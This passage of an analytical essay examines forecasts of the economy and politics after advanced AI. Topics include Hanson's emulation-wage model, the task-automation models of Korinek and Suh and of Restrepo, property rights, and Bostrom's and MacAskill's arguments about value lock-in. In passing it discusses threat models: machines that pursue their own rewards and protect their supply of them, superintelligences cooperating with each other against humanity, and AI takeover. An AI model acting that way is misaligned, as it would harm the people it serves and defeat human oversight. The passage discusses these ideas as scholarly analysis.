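Y = K^0.4 · L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines and so on) and L is the number of workers. What one more worker adds, and so what a worker earns, is

w = 0.6 · (K/L)^0.4

Suppose workers earn $50,000 a year and a copy costs $500 a year to run. Making copies stays profitable until pay falls a hundredfold. If capital is fixed, this takes a 100,000-fold increase in the number of workers, because 100,000^0.4 = 100. Output grows only a thousandfold, so each worker produces a hundredth as much as before. Workers as a group still receive 60% of all income, but almost all of it now pays for running the copies.

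Capital wouldn't stay fixed for long, because each unit of it would earn a thousand times as much as before, and investors would rush to build more. Here is what happens with 100,000 times as many workers and different amounts of capital, all compared with the start:

| Capital | Pay per worker | Output | Earnings of each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1/100 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
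| 10 times | 1/40 | 2,500 times | 250 times |
| 1,000 times | about 1/6 | 16,000 times | 16 times |
| 100,000 times | same as before | 100,000 times | same as before |

More capital raises pay only for a while. In the second row a worker earns $1,250, which is more than a copy costs, so owners keep making copies until there are a million times as many workers as at the start and pay is back at $500. Pay stays high only if capital grows as fast as the number of workers, and a factory takes longer to build than a copy takes to make.

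Cheaper computers would lower the running cost, while a shortage of energy or land would raise it. In a shortage, though, the extra pay would go to whoever owned the energy or land.

### Hanson's lawyer

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, applied this reasoning to copies of human brains. After nine years of working on AI, he thought designing an intelligent machine might be one of the hardest tasks there is. He thought people might learn to copy a brain sooner, by modelling each small part and its connections, much as a programmer can move a program to a new computer without understanding how it works. He called the copies uploads, and later emulations, or ems.

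Hanson agreed that the future usually holds too many possibilities to predict, but he thought this scenario was an exception. An emulation would have a human mind with human motives, so what economists know about people should apply to it.

His example was an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more lawyers like her. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she might agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on a lawyer's wages. If those wages are high enough, the copy could start out in debt for its own computer and body. A lawyer who reasons like this keeps agreeing to copies until pay falls to the lowest level she would accept.

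Other lawyers might refuse, but a few willing ones would be enough to push pay down, provided there were too many of them to conspire to keep it up. Pay for contract lawyers would fall to about the lowest wage any capable lawyer would accept, and copies of that one person could make up much of the profession. In trades where no upload had any training, copies would borrow money to learn. Hanson thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers', because early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

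He didn't think this had to be bad for everyone else. Total wealth would rise, and someone who owned a share of it could stop working and still get richer. He argued that governments should tax uploads and compensate people who lost out, since a ban would only move the technology to another country. He advised readers to own assets other than their ability to work.

### A faster economy

Hanson added a forecast of economic growth in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years since industry arrived. Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast. If another such change happened, he wrote, the economy would double every week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives three months and about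 three weeks.)

Two past changes are weak evidence for a third, and Hanson called the older estimates speculative. His economic argument is stronger. In rich countries about two-thirds of all income goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for workers would matter far more than an improvement in any single industry. People could also build machine workers much faster than they can raise children.

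Machines can replace people at some tasks while making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, hurt saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. So far, the second effect has mostly been stronger, which is why machines have not already lowered wages. Hanson pictured human tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. An emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks, so the landscape would have a wide plateau at one height, and a small further rise in the sea would flood nearly all of it. A few jobs might remain, such as serving rich people who insist on human servants.

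### The Age of Em and its critics

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) takes the same method much further. He assumes one new technology, cheap brain emulation, and works out what standard physics, computer science and social science imply. He predicts that most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, that they would crowd into a few very dense cities, and that a typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as we do. Many copies would exist only long enough to do one task. Ordinary people would live on their investments, mostly far from the em cities. The era might last only a year or two, though it would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em.

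A forecast with so many details is almost certainly wrong somewhere. If twenty independent predictions each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1%. We should still expect sixteen to be right, which would be impressive for a forecast about a world that Vinge called unknowable.

Critics have mostly accepted Hanson's method but doubted his assumptions. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, doubts that ems would be conscious, and thinks owners would copy the most docile people and treat the copies as slaves. Hanson had already suggested in IEEE Spectrum that docile minds might be the most productive, and that trillions of copies of a few of them might do most of the work. He also argued that his economic conclusions hold whether the machines are slaves, free workers or debtors. He is right about pay, because a slave who costs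 $500 a year to run competes with other workers just as a free worker on $500 does. But Caplan's objection matters for the book's many claims about what the ems' lives would be like.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found the em world too familiar. He argued that people who could run a mind as software would also want to edit it, and could cut whatever didn't help it work until little that was human remained. Hanson's answer assumes that engineers will copy brains without understanding them, so they can make only crude changes, such as the software equivalent of drugs. His forecast therefore applies to the period after people can copy a brain but before they can redesign one. Alexander could reasonably think this period would be short.

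### Language models came first

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and companies already sell AI systems that write, program and answer questions. They built these systems, known as language models, by training large neural networks on text. The order Hanson assumed in 1994 therefore looks wrong. That doesn't refute a conditional forecast, but a forecast whose condition fails tells us nothing by itself. To find out what we can still use, we have to ask what each prediction needed:

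| Hanson's prediction | What it depends on | Does it apply to language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls to the running cost | Cheap copies that can do the job | Yes, in jobs they can do |
| A few minds do most of the work | Copying is much cheaper than training | Yes |
| Pay stops falling at the least a copy will accept | Copies that can refuse | No, while their owners decide |
| Copies gossip, fall in love and make art | Human brains | Unknown |

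The wage argument is simpler for language models than for emulations. Hanson's argument required a lawyer willing to work for little, whereas the owner of a language model doesn't need its consent. The price of the model's work could still stay above its running cost if few companies were able to offer a good enough model. Hanson expected something similar for uploads, because sellers would have to recover the cost of training the first copy.

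*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that companies could run about 25 times as many equally able AI systems each year, which gives a rough idea of how fast copies could multiply. The estimate relies on a tenfold yearly fall in cost, which is based partly on one price comparison. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens (pieces of words), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount.

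Other figures suggest that 25 is, if anything, low. The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of ability had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last. It has since estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the same tenfold fall in cost gives 33. But prices may not track costs, because a company can sell at a loss. Customers also tend to move to the newest models, many of which use far more computing for each answer, so the number of AI systems at the frontier grows more slowly than the number at a fixed level of ability.

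If AI systems did as much work as all people, and their number then grew 25-fold a year, the workforce would be 100,000 times today's in about 3.6 years. Other capital growing at 5% a year would have increased by less than a fifth, so under the formula above pay would fall almost a hundredfold. This would only happen if AI systems could do every job, including physical ones. Today's systems are much better at some tasks than others, so the formula, which treats all work alike, can't describe the years before then.

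### Wages that rise before they fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as many small tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do.) The tasks differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them, and as technology improves, machines take over harder ones. The tasks also depend on each other, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

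Automation then has two opposite effects on pay. Output of the automated tasks becomes plentiful, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the people whose tasks machines have taken over crowd into the remaining ones, which pushes pay down. With a fixed amount of capital, the second effect eventually wins. People stop being scarcer than capital once the share of automated tasks reaches

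Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

With equal amounts of capital and labour, measured by how much work each can do, the threshold is one half. With ten times as much capital as labour, it is 10/11, or about 91%. In a simulation of the second case, wages rise faster and faster until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the threshold. Decades of rising wages would therefore be no reason to conclude that wages will keep rising.

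With investment, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the growth of capital, since new capital makes the remaining workers more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, wages rise along with output, which grows by about 2% a year according to Korinek's summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows around ten times as fast and wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, so wages collapse and then recover once there is enough capital.

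The forecast depends mainly on whether some human tasks are out of reach for machines, and for how long. People could also decide to keep some jobs for themselves, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Economics alone can't predict that choice, because it depends on what people want.

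### Work that nobody bothers to automate

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo divides work into two kinds. An economy needs more and more bottleneck work, such as producing energy or doing science, to keep growing, but it can grow without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics. He concludes that if AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing, machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still help. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

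Fortune (2026) reported this as good news of a sort, since most jobs may not be important enough to automate. But those jobs wouldn't pay well, and some would stay with people because they do the work too cheaply to be worth replacing. In Restrepo's model, nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers, because an employer would otherwise switch to computers. If the computing needed to replace an hour of your work rents for $2, you will earn at most $2 an hour, however rich the economy becomes.

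As computing grows and the value of human work stays capped, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Eight billion people therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power as their machines. If hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take 12 to 17 years for computers to catch up, or less if programs became more efficient. He cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible by comparison.

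Restrepo nonetheless expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, while Hanson expects most people to be unable to live on theirs. They disagree mainly because Restrepo assumes machines can produce more of every essential input, so each extra unit of computing adds the same amount to output. In the formula with fixed capital, each extra worker adds less than the last. Who is closer to the truth depends on whether some essential input stays scarce whatever machines do. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource such as minerals could halt growth and make wages collapse. Energy and matter are limited in this way, though a civilisation might take a long time to reach the limit.

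### Living on capital

In Restrepo's model, average wages hold up, but people share in later growth only if they own some of the computing power. If wages collapse instead, as Hanson expects and as they do in Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, most people would need income from something other than work. The writer Martin Ford raised this problem in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), asking how people would keep buying things after wages collapsed. Hanson answered that human incomes could rise rapidly if people kept a constant fraction of all capital.

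In the example with fixed capital, someone whose investments used to earn a hundredth of their salary would now earn ten times their old salary from those investments. Someone with no investments would have only a hundredth of their old salary. Today, most people's largest asset is their ability to work, so the outcome depends on who owns capital beforehand and whether their property rights last.

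In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect full automation to make inequality much worse. The French economist Thomas Piketty claimed that the rich will keep pulling ahead unless governments redistribute wealth. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right after full automation. When capital needs workers, accumulating more of it lowers what each unit earns and raises wages, which limits how far its owners can get ahead. That limit disappears if capital can do the work by itself.

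Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in 2026 that economists' models of this kind assume today's institutions and agents will still exist. The models' equations do contain such assumptions. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single representative household owns all the labour and capital. When its wages collapse, it gets the money back as a return on capital, so nobody can become poor. Restrepo assumes competitive markets and treats AI as computing power that the economy puts to its most productive use. In neither model can a machine own property, lobby a government or decide what the economy should produce.

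This objection mainly weakens claims about who will be well off. It weakens the argument for a cap on wages much less, because that argument requires only that employers are free to choose whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. But if one company or government owned all the machines, even the cap could fail, because the owner could employ people at any wage it liked, or not at all.

### Minds that nobody can count

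Vinge raised a more basic doubt about whether there would be separate workers to pay. He expected superhuman minds to communicate at very high bandwidth, so that pieces of them could merge and separate as a problem required. He thought our ideas of good and evil assume "isolated, immutable minds", and the L in the production formula assumes them too. If a thousand copies pool their memories every second, it isn't clear whether to count them as a thousand workers or one.

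Language models already raise this question in a mild form. A single model can hold a very large number of conversations at once, and its makers can train it on them. Engineers can also average two models that started from the same training and get one that works. Even ems, which would begin as separate people, might not keep separate loyalties. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that copies of one person could form groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group might not compete on price the way Hanson's lawyers do.

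Hanson largely agreed with Vinge here. He wrote that the upload era would end once people could merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that it was "particularly hard to project beyond this point." He saw the argument about copied lawyers as a forecast for the upload era only.

Restrepo's approach avoids part of the problem by counting computing power instead of workers. An hour of computing has a price whether it runs one large mind or a thousand small ones. But this works only if output depends little on how the computing is divided among minds. Suppose a mind using s units of computing produces s^1.1 units of work. A thousand units of computing then produce about 2,000 units of work as one mind but only 1,000 as a thousand separate minds, so owners would merge their machines, and the largest mind would have an advantage over the others. If the exponent is 0.9, the single mind produces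 only about 500 units, and the economy would consist of many small minds competing for work.

Nobody knows which exponent is right for minds beyond our own. It may vary by task and change with the technology. The wage argument is fairly reliable if minds stay small and numerous. If they merge into a few very large ones, prices could reflect bargains among those few, and we would have to know what they wanted to predict prices. A person offering them an hour's work would still compete with the computing that could do the same job.

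## Values and institutions that are fixed early

If a few very large minds ended up with most of the world's wealth, we would have to know what they wanted before we could predict much. In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Bostrom suggested that we might be able to predict the world after superintelligence by working out what its makers will value. He reasoned that people will build the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values, and that it will then have the technology to make the world conform to those values.

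### The track hypothesis

Bostrom expected the world to settle into a state that realizes some plausible value as fully as possible. He called a value plausible if many of the most influential people would probably hold it around the time someone built the first superintelligence. Once the world started towards such a state, it would keep going until it got there. He called this the track hypothesis.

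*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) illustrates the idea with an invented story in which every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, with about equal probability. Its followers are so zealous that it takes over the Earth, using drugs and implanted electrodes to win converts. It then turns as much of the universe as it can into what it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer. A forecaster who knew all this couldn't say which religion would win or when it would finish, but could narrow the distant future to two possibilities.

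He also offered six more realistic end points: as much pleasure as possible, the average of what people now want to want, deep or religious experience, reproduction, practical power such as safety and computing, and annihilation. He didn't endorse any of them. If the six were equally likely, a forecaster would have 2.6 bits of uncertainty left about the fate of everything within reach.

Bostrom thought the list could be this short because of higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. He argued that when people can edit their own desires, the higher-order ones will prevail, and that few of those may be widely held among powerful people. In a July 1997 message to the Extropians mailing list, he said one could argue that the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that builds the first superintelligence will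 determine all later development in a growing sphere around the Earth.

The track hypothesis needs all of the following to be true:

1. Influential people share only a few basic values.
2. The makers succeed in giving the superintelligence one of those values.
3. The superintelligence keeps it.
4. No rival can stop the superintelligence from acting on it.
5. The value picks out one particular state of the world as best.

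Bostrom knew that the makers of a superintelligence could fail to give it their values. He thought a superintelligence that wants only to turn the universe into park benches was plausible, except that it is hard to see why anyone would build one. He thought unintended values would require "a serious mistake". But such a mistake could easily happen if the machine learns its goals in training, like the robot that might come to prefer red floors. If the chance of such a mistake were 40%, each of Bostrom's six end points would have a 10% chance, and the other 40% would be spread over a huge number of outcomes that nobody had listed.

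Bostrom did find one limit on what a lasting goal could be. If a machine understands and controls its own workings and its makers reward it with pleasure, it has no reason to do the work they set, because it can switch on the pleasure directly. He concluded that such a machine needs a goal outside itself, such as solving a physics problem, since feeling as if it had solved the problem wouldn't achieve the goal. If he is right, a machine whose makers mistakenly made it want its own rewards might ignore the rest of the world, apart from whatever it needed to protect its supply of them.

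In 1998, Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to be better than humans at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it, so he thought their makers' values wouldn't matter much. He later gave up this view. Bostrom disagreed with it because he thought any tendency to "revolt" in favour of a worthier goal would be at most a feature of human psychology, which a superintelligence needn't share.

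The hypothesis is also harder to defend if several groups build superintelligence at about the same time. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be many competing agents. In the same debate, Sandberg listed the conditions under which the first owner of a technology could dominate everyone else. Rivals must be unable to stop the technology, even by hiding. The owner must be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from building something similar, able to detect attempts, and willing to act even if desperate rivals might retaliate irrationally. The United States had nuclear weapons first and still couldn't prevent others from getting them. Sandberg expected superintelligence to emerge in the same way, among competing groups and after many prototypes.

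With several makers, each region might follow its own course. The makers might also trade. If one wanted as many happy minds as possible and another wanted to preserve the Earth's wildlife, each could get almost everything it wanted, and the result would not match any single value on the list.

Many human values don't specify a best state of the world. Parents often want their children to decide for themselves how to live, and a superintelligence that faithfully served this wish would leave the future open. MacAskill counts a set of values as persisting even if it includes rules for how those values should change. We could therefore know the values of a superintelligence's makers exactly and still be unable to predict what future they would lead to.

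### Storing a goal

The makers' values can matter in a million years only if something preserves them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make such preservation technically feasible. They thought people could store a detailed description of almost any set of goals without loss and build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

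Before that paper, the case was thin. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest points of his argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

The part about storage is now fairly solid. Suppose a description of a goal takes up 10 trillion bits, roughly the size of a large AI model, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about 10 million errors a year. But a computer can keep several copies, compare them once a year, and set each bit to whatever most of the copies show. An error then gets through only if most copies of the same bit flip in the same year:

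| Copies | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million a year |
| 3 | 30 a year |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in about 3 billion years |
| 9 | 1 in about 800 trillion years |

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy all nine if they were in one building, and a saboteur could alter them all at once, so the owners would have to keep the copies far apart and guard them.

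Preserving a constitution doesn't ensure that anyone obeys it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how an institution could enforce one. A dominant power could train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then either give that AI control of the police and the army or make every police and military machine loyal to the same constitution. It would also store copies of the original AI in several places. Because the working AIs would learn and change over the years, someone would occasionally load the original and ask it whether they were still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

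Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would need to verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty, which nobody can do yet.

Madison's ghost couldn't rule on a case about computer software until somebody explained software to him, and the explanation might decide the case. An AI loaded from storage after a million years would have the same problem. The longer it has been stored, the more it has to learn about the world before it can judge anything, and whoever teaches it can influence its verdict. An exact copy therefore protects the constitution best in a world that changes little.

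Hanson has argued on his blog that large organisations, legal codes and software systems tend to become harder to adapt as they age, and that a world government might decay in the same way. Rivals usually replace a decaying company or state, but a world government would have none, so it might last a long time while getting worse at what it was set up to do.

### Removing the causes of change

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an existing state of affairs ends. If the rate is constant, the average lifetime is one divided by the rate. At 1% a year, an institution lasts 100 years on average, and its chance of surviving for 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. At one in a million a year, it lasts a million years on average and has a 99.9% chance of surviving the first thousand.

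Hazards from different causes roughly add up. Suppose ten independent causes each have a 0.1% chance per year of ending a regime, for a total of about 1%. If its rulers eliminate nine of them, the regime lasts 1,000 years on average. For it to last a million, they would also have to deal with the tenth, and with any others too rare for them to have noticed. The case for extreme persistence therefore requires future technology to remove almost every cause of change.

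MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that it might. Rulers have so far lost control because they die, can't determine what the next generation will value, and can't build institutions that reliably represent them after death. Unexpected events have also upset their plans. His mechanisms match these causes one by one:

| What has ended past regimes | What might remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Very long lives, or copies of the ruler |
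| The next generation wants something else | Choosing what new beings will want |
| Rulers change their minds | Editing one's own mind to fix a belief |
| Officials bend the rules | AI enforcers checked against a stored original |
| New technology upsets the balance of power | Having already invented nearly everything |
| Outsiders invade | One dominant power, or unbreakable defences |

If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Biological rulers might also live very long if AI helped scientists stop ageing. But a ruler who never dies can still change, and we don't know whether people who lived for a thousand years would become wiser or more set in their ways.

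MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose preferences their makers can choose. A dictator could therefore create subjects who sincerely support him, and wouldn't need to spy on them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones don't share their views. If moral progress works the same way, people who could design their successors might stop it by accident, by giving them the beliefs that seemed right at the time.

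People may also become able to edit their own minds. A believer might choose to be permanently certain of his religion. A political loyalist might do the same with her beliefs to prove her devotion, and others might be pressured to follow. This matters for the distant future only if the people who do it also hold power for a very long time.

MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion would probably leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest, because a small lead can grow quickly when capabilities are growing quickly. He also thinks global dictators would tend to be worse than the average person, since those who fight hardest for power are more likely to be cruel and narcissistic.

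A ruler might achieve all this without controlling the whole world for ever from the first day, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can hold on to power for ten years might use those years to make the next twenty safe, then use those twenty to make the next forty safe, and so on. If it has a 5% chance of failing at each stage, it has a 42% chance of surviving 17 stages, which would take about 1.3 million years. A regime that faced the same 5% risk every ten years would last about 200 years on average. The difference comes entirely from assuming that each stage lets the government secure twice as much time as the last, and no government has yet shown that this is possible.

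### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that events before 2100 will settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as expected variance, about how good or bad the long-run future will be. He attributes most of this to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

The estimate could mean that this century has a one in three chance of settling everything and will otherwise settle nothing, or that it is certain to settle part of the matter. If the future will be either very good or very bad, and each seems equally likely today, we would get a fall of one third if someone in 2100 could say with 79% confidence which it will be.

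The figure is MacAskill's own estimate, which he supports with arguments rather than a model. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated chance of AGI by 2100, on one definition, was 90% at the time. He thinks AGI would more likely than not cause explosive technological and industrial growth. Most of the mechanisms he describes would then arrive within a few years or decades of one another. Some people would try to use them, because people in power usually try to keep it, and would have more to gain from doing so if they could live indefinitely.

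The estimate depends heavily on the middle steps, as some invented numbers show. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century, a 60% chance of then leading to explosive growth, and there is a 60% chance that somebody then settles the future, the product is 32%, close to MacAskill's third. If the last two chances are 40% each, the product is 14%. Reasonable people could hold either view, so the estimate reflects MacAskill's beliefs more than what the evidence requires.

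He cites historical evidence that people would try. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Brin similarly wrote in the 1998 debate that most human cultures had suppressed individualism and suspicion of authority because these threatened their rulers.

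The Cathars are a mixed precedent, however. Innocent wanted a Europe united in one faith, and that unity lasted only until the Reformation, three centuries later, but the Cathars are still gone. A church, a law or a set of values needs people to keep carrying it on, while a group that has been wiped out stays gone without anyone's effort. We should therefore expect destruction to be easier to make permanent than rule.

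### How long things have lasted

Scholars have measured the lifetimes of national constitutions more carefully than those of any other institution. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that a typical constitution written since 1789 lasts about 19 years, which means its chance of ending in any given year is roughly 4 or 5%. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead wouldn't govern the living.

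But some constitutions must be much sturdier than others. If every constitution had a 5% chance of ending each year, the chance of one lasting as long as the American one has, 237 years so far, would be about 1 in 190,000. Suppose that nine institutions in ten have a 1% chance of ending each year and one in ten has a one-in-a-million chance. After 1,000 years, about 10% of them will still exist, and practically all of those will be the sturdy kind. A forecast for the distant future therefore depends almost entirely on how likely it is that very sturdy institutions exist, and not on how long a typical one lasts.

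Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend and when many groups helped write them. This is some evidence against trying to preserve a constitution by making it impossible to amend. Rigid constitutions seem to break when circumstances change, though an AI army might be able to prevent that.

We also have to define what it means for an institution to last. The English monarchy is more than a thousand years old, with one gap of eleven years, but a medieval king would hardly recognise the job. Someone who predicted in 1200 that England would still have a king in 2026 would have been right, but would have known very little about how England would be governed.

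Some researchers think old events have lasting effects even where institutions have changed completely. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) reported that German towns whose inhabitants murdered Jews during the plague of 1348 to 1350 were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) found less equal attitudes to women among descendants of people who farmed with ploughs.

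The economist Morgan Kelly challenged much of this literature in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent evidence. If 100 villages lie in ten valleys, and all the villages in each valley are alike, we have only 10 observations, and the usual formula understates the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.2. A result that seemed to have a 1 in 16,000 chance of arising by luck would then have a chance of about 1 in 5.

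Kelly examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical cause in each with random patterns that varied smoothly from place to place, as real geography does. The random patterns often explained the modern differences at least as well as the history had. Some economists think his corrections are too severe, and he didn't show that the past has no lasting effects. But the published results are much weaker evidence of persistence than they appear.

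Even if all the studies were sound, they would support only modest forecasts. Researchers looked for things that had persisted, and the many things that vanished don't make it into journals. Voigtländer and Voth found less persistence in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. A world that changes quickly after superintelligence might resemble those towns more than isolated ones.

The historical record suggests starting with a high hazard rate for institutions, so anyone who expects one to last a million years has to show why the old causes of change will stop. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably and then stops with the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that past flux doesn't guarantee future flux. But we know a roulette wheel will stop because we know about friction, and his mechanisms would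 have to stop change in civilisation as friction stops the wheel.

### Slow institutions and the survival of property

Institutions could also shape the future by being slow. In the 1998 debate, the philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose, because they first had to reorganise how they worked. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which superintelligences join the existing economy and speed it up.

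More's argument is good for the early years but weakens as machines do more of the work, since a superintelligence that deals mainly with other machines needn't wait for human institutions to decide. He partly allowed for this by making his forecast depend on how many superintelligences there are, how far they outperform people, and whether advanced robotics arrives first. Slowness also differs from lock-in, because a slow institution gives people time to adjust to a change that can still happen in full.

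Property is the institution that matters most to anyone who hopes to live on investments after wages collapse, as Hanson expects people to do. He thinks it would survive because machines would need property law among themselves. Workers today could seize the savings of retired people, who produce little, but they mostly don't, partly because everyone else who saves would then feel unsafe. If machines held their wealth under the same laws and courts as ours, robbing people would put the machines' wealth at risk too.

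His critics reply that machines could tell the two cases apart. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people couldn't understand the machines' code well enough to take part in their agreements. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, states would no longer need people enough to protect them.

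Some property rights have lasted for centuries, while others have been taken away by law. Yale University owns a bond that a Dutch water board issued in 1648, and the board's successor still pays interest on it, despite the fall of the Dutch Republic and two foreign occupations. American Indian tribes, however, held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million by 1934. They lost much of that land through laws Congress passed while other Americans' property was secure. A legal system can evidently protect most owners while stripping one group of its property, if that group is easy to identify and has little power. Humans might be such a group in an economy of machines.

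The Dutch bond also shows that a right can survive and become almost worthless. The board long ago cut the interest rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the bond now pays about €11 a year. If the economy doubled every year, any fixed income's share of the economy would fall to a millionth of its original size within 20 years.

If territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches a star system first can keep it without legal protection. MacAskill points out that the first division of the stars could then matter forever. If each system belonged to whoever reached it first, the groups with the most power at the start of settlement would keep nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and even a carefully designed scheme could turn out badly if its designers had the wrong principles. Later trades and gifts would change who owns what, but they would start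 from that first division.

### Lasting, and knowing what will last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the world is locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. *What is lock-in* collects other definitions, which require that a property will very probably hold for a very long time, or that a singleton's values never change. MacAskill prefers the definition based on uncertainty because it also covers rulers who could change course but won't, and events that strongly influence the outcome without making anything permanent. For example, he thinks that whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence could affect the long-run future even if the winner's system of government later changed completely.

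Under this definition, we can also be confident that lock-in will happen without knowing what will be locked in. Suppose we were certain that one of eight equally likely constitutions would stay in force for a million years. We would still have 3 bits of uncertainty about which one, the same as if we expected it to last a week. Or suppose we think there is a 50% chance that some set of values becomes permanent and that, if one does, the most likely set has a 20% chance of being the one. That set then has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, so our best guess about the content would still probably be wrong.

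Predicting which values and institutions will be fixed early requires an ordinary political forecast of who will be in power at the time and what they will want. Some such forecasts are feasible for the next few years. A forecaster can list the companies and countries most likely to build superintelligence first and study what their leaders say they want. Beyond those years, forecasters would probably struggle as much as Tetlock's specialists did with borders.

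Even if we knew who would win, we might not know whether the result would be good. MacAskill requires that an event's effects last and that they change the expected value of the future, but he gives less support for the second claim than for the claim that they could last. In *Better Futures* (2025), he writes that we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like.

Some of the 1998 commentators expected the opposite of lock-in. Chislenko thought that large, stable systems would dissolve and that the idea of a fixed identity would become obsolete. He instead imagined chains of systems that create one another for temporary purposes. Such a world would have little to lock in, and the selection argument would be a better guide to it than anyone's original values.

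Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look, which Hanson compares to a thickening fog. If lock-in does happen, this would stop being true of whatever had been locked in, and a prediction about the next million years could be nearly as reliable as one about the next ten. People alive just after the event would be best placed to make that prediction, because they could read the constitution or see who owned the stars. Forecasters working before then have to guess what will be locked in, so their uncertainty about the millionth year is mostly uncertainty about what happens in a few years that may come this century.

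## Whether unpredictability is a reason not to prepare

If the distant future depends on what happens in a few years of this century, people who can influence those years may influence a great deal. Some people conclude that there is no point in trying, because nobody can see what the influence would lead to. Their argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can foresee the world after superintelligence.
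2. People can't aim at effects that nobody can foresee.
3. So people should put effort only into what happens before superintelligence.

### How much foresight an aim needs

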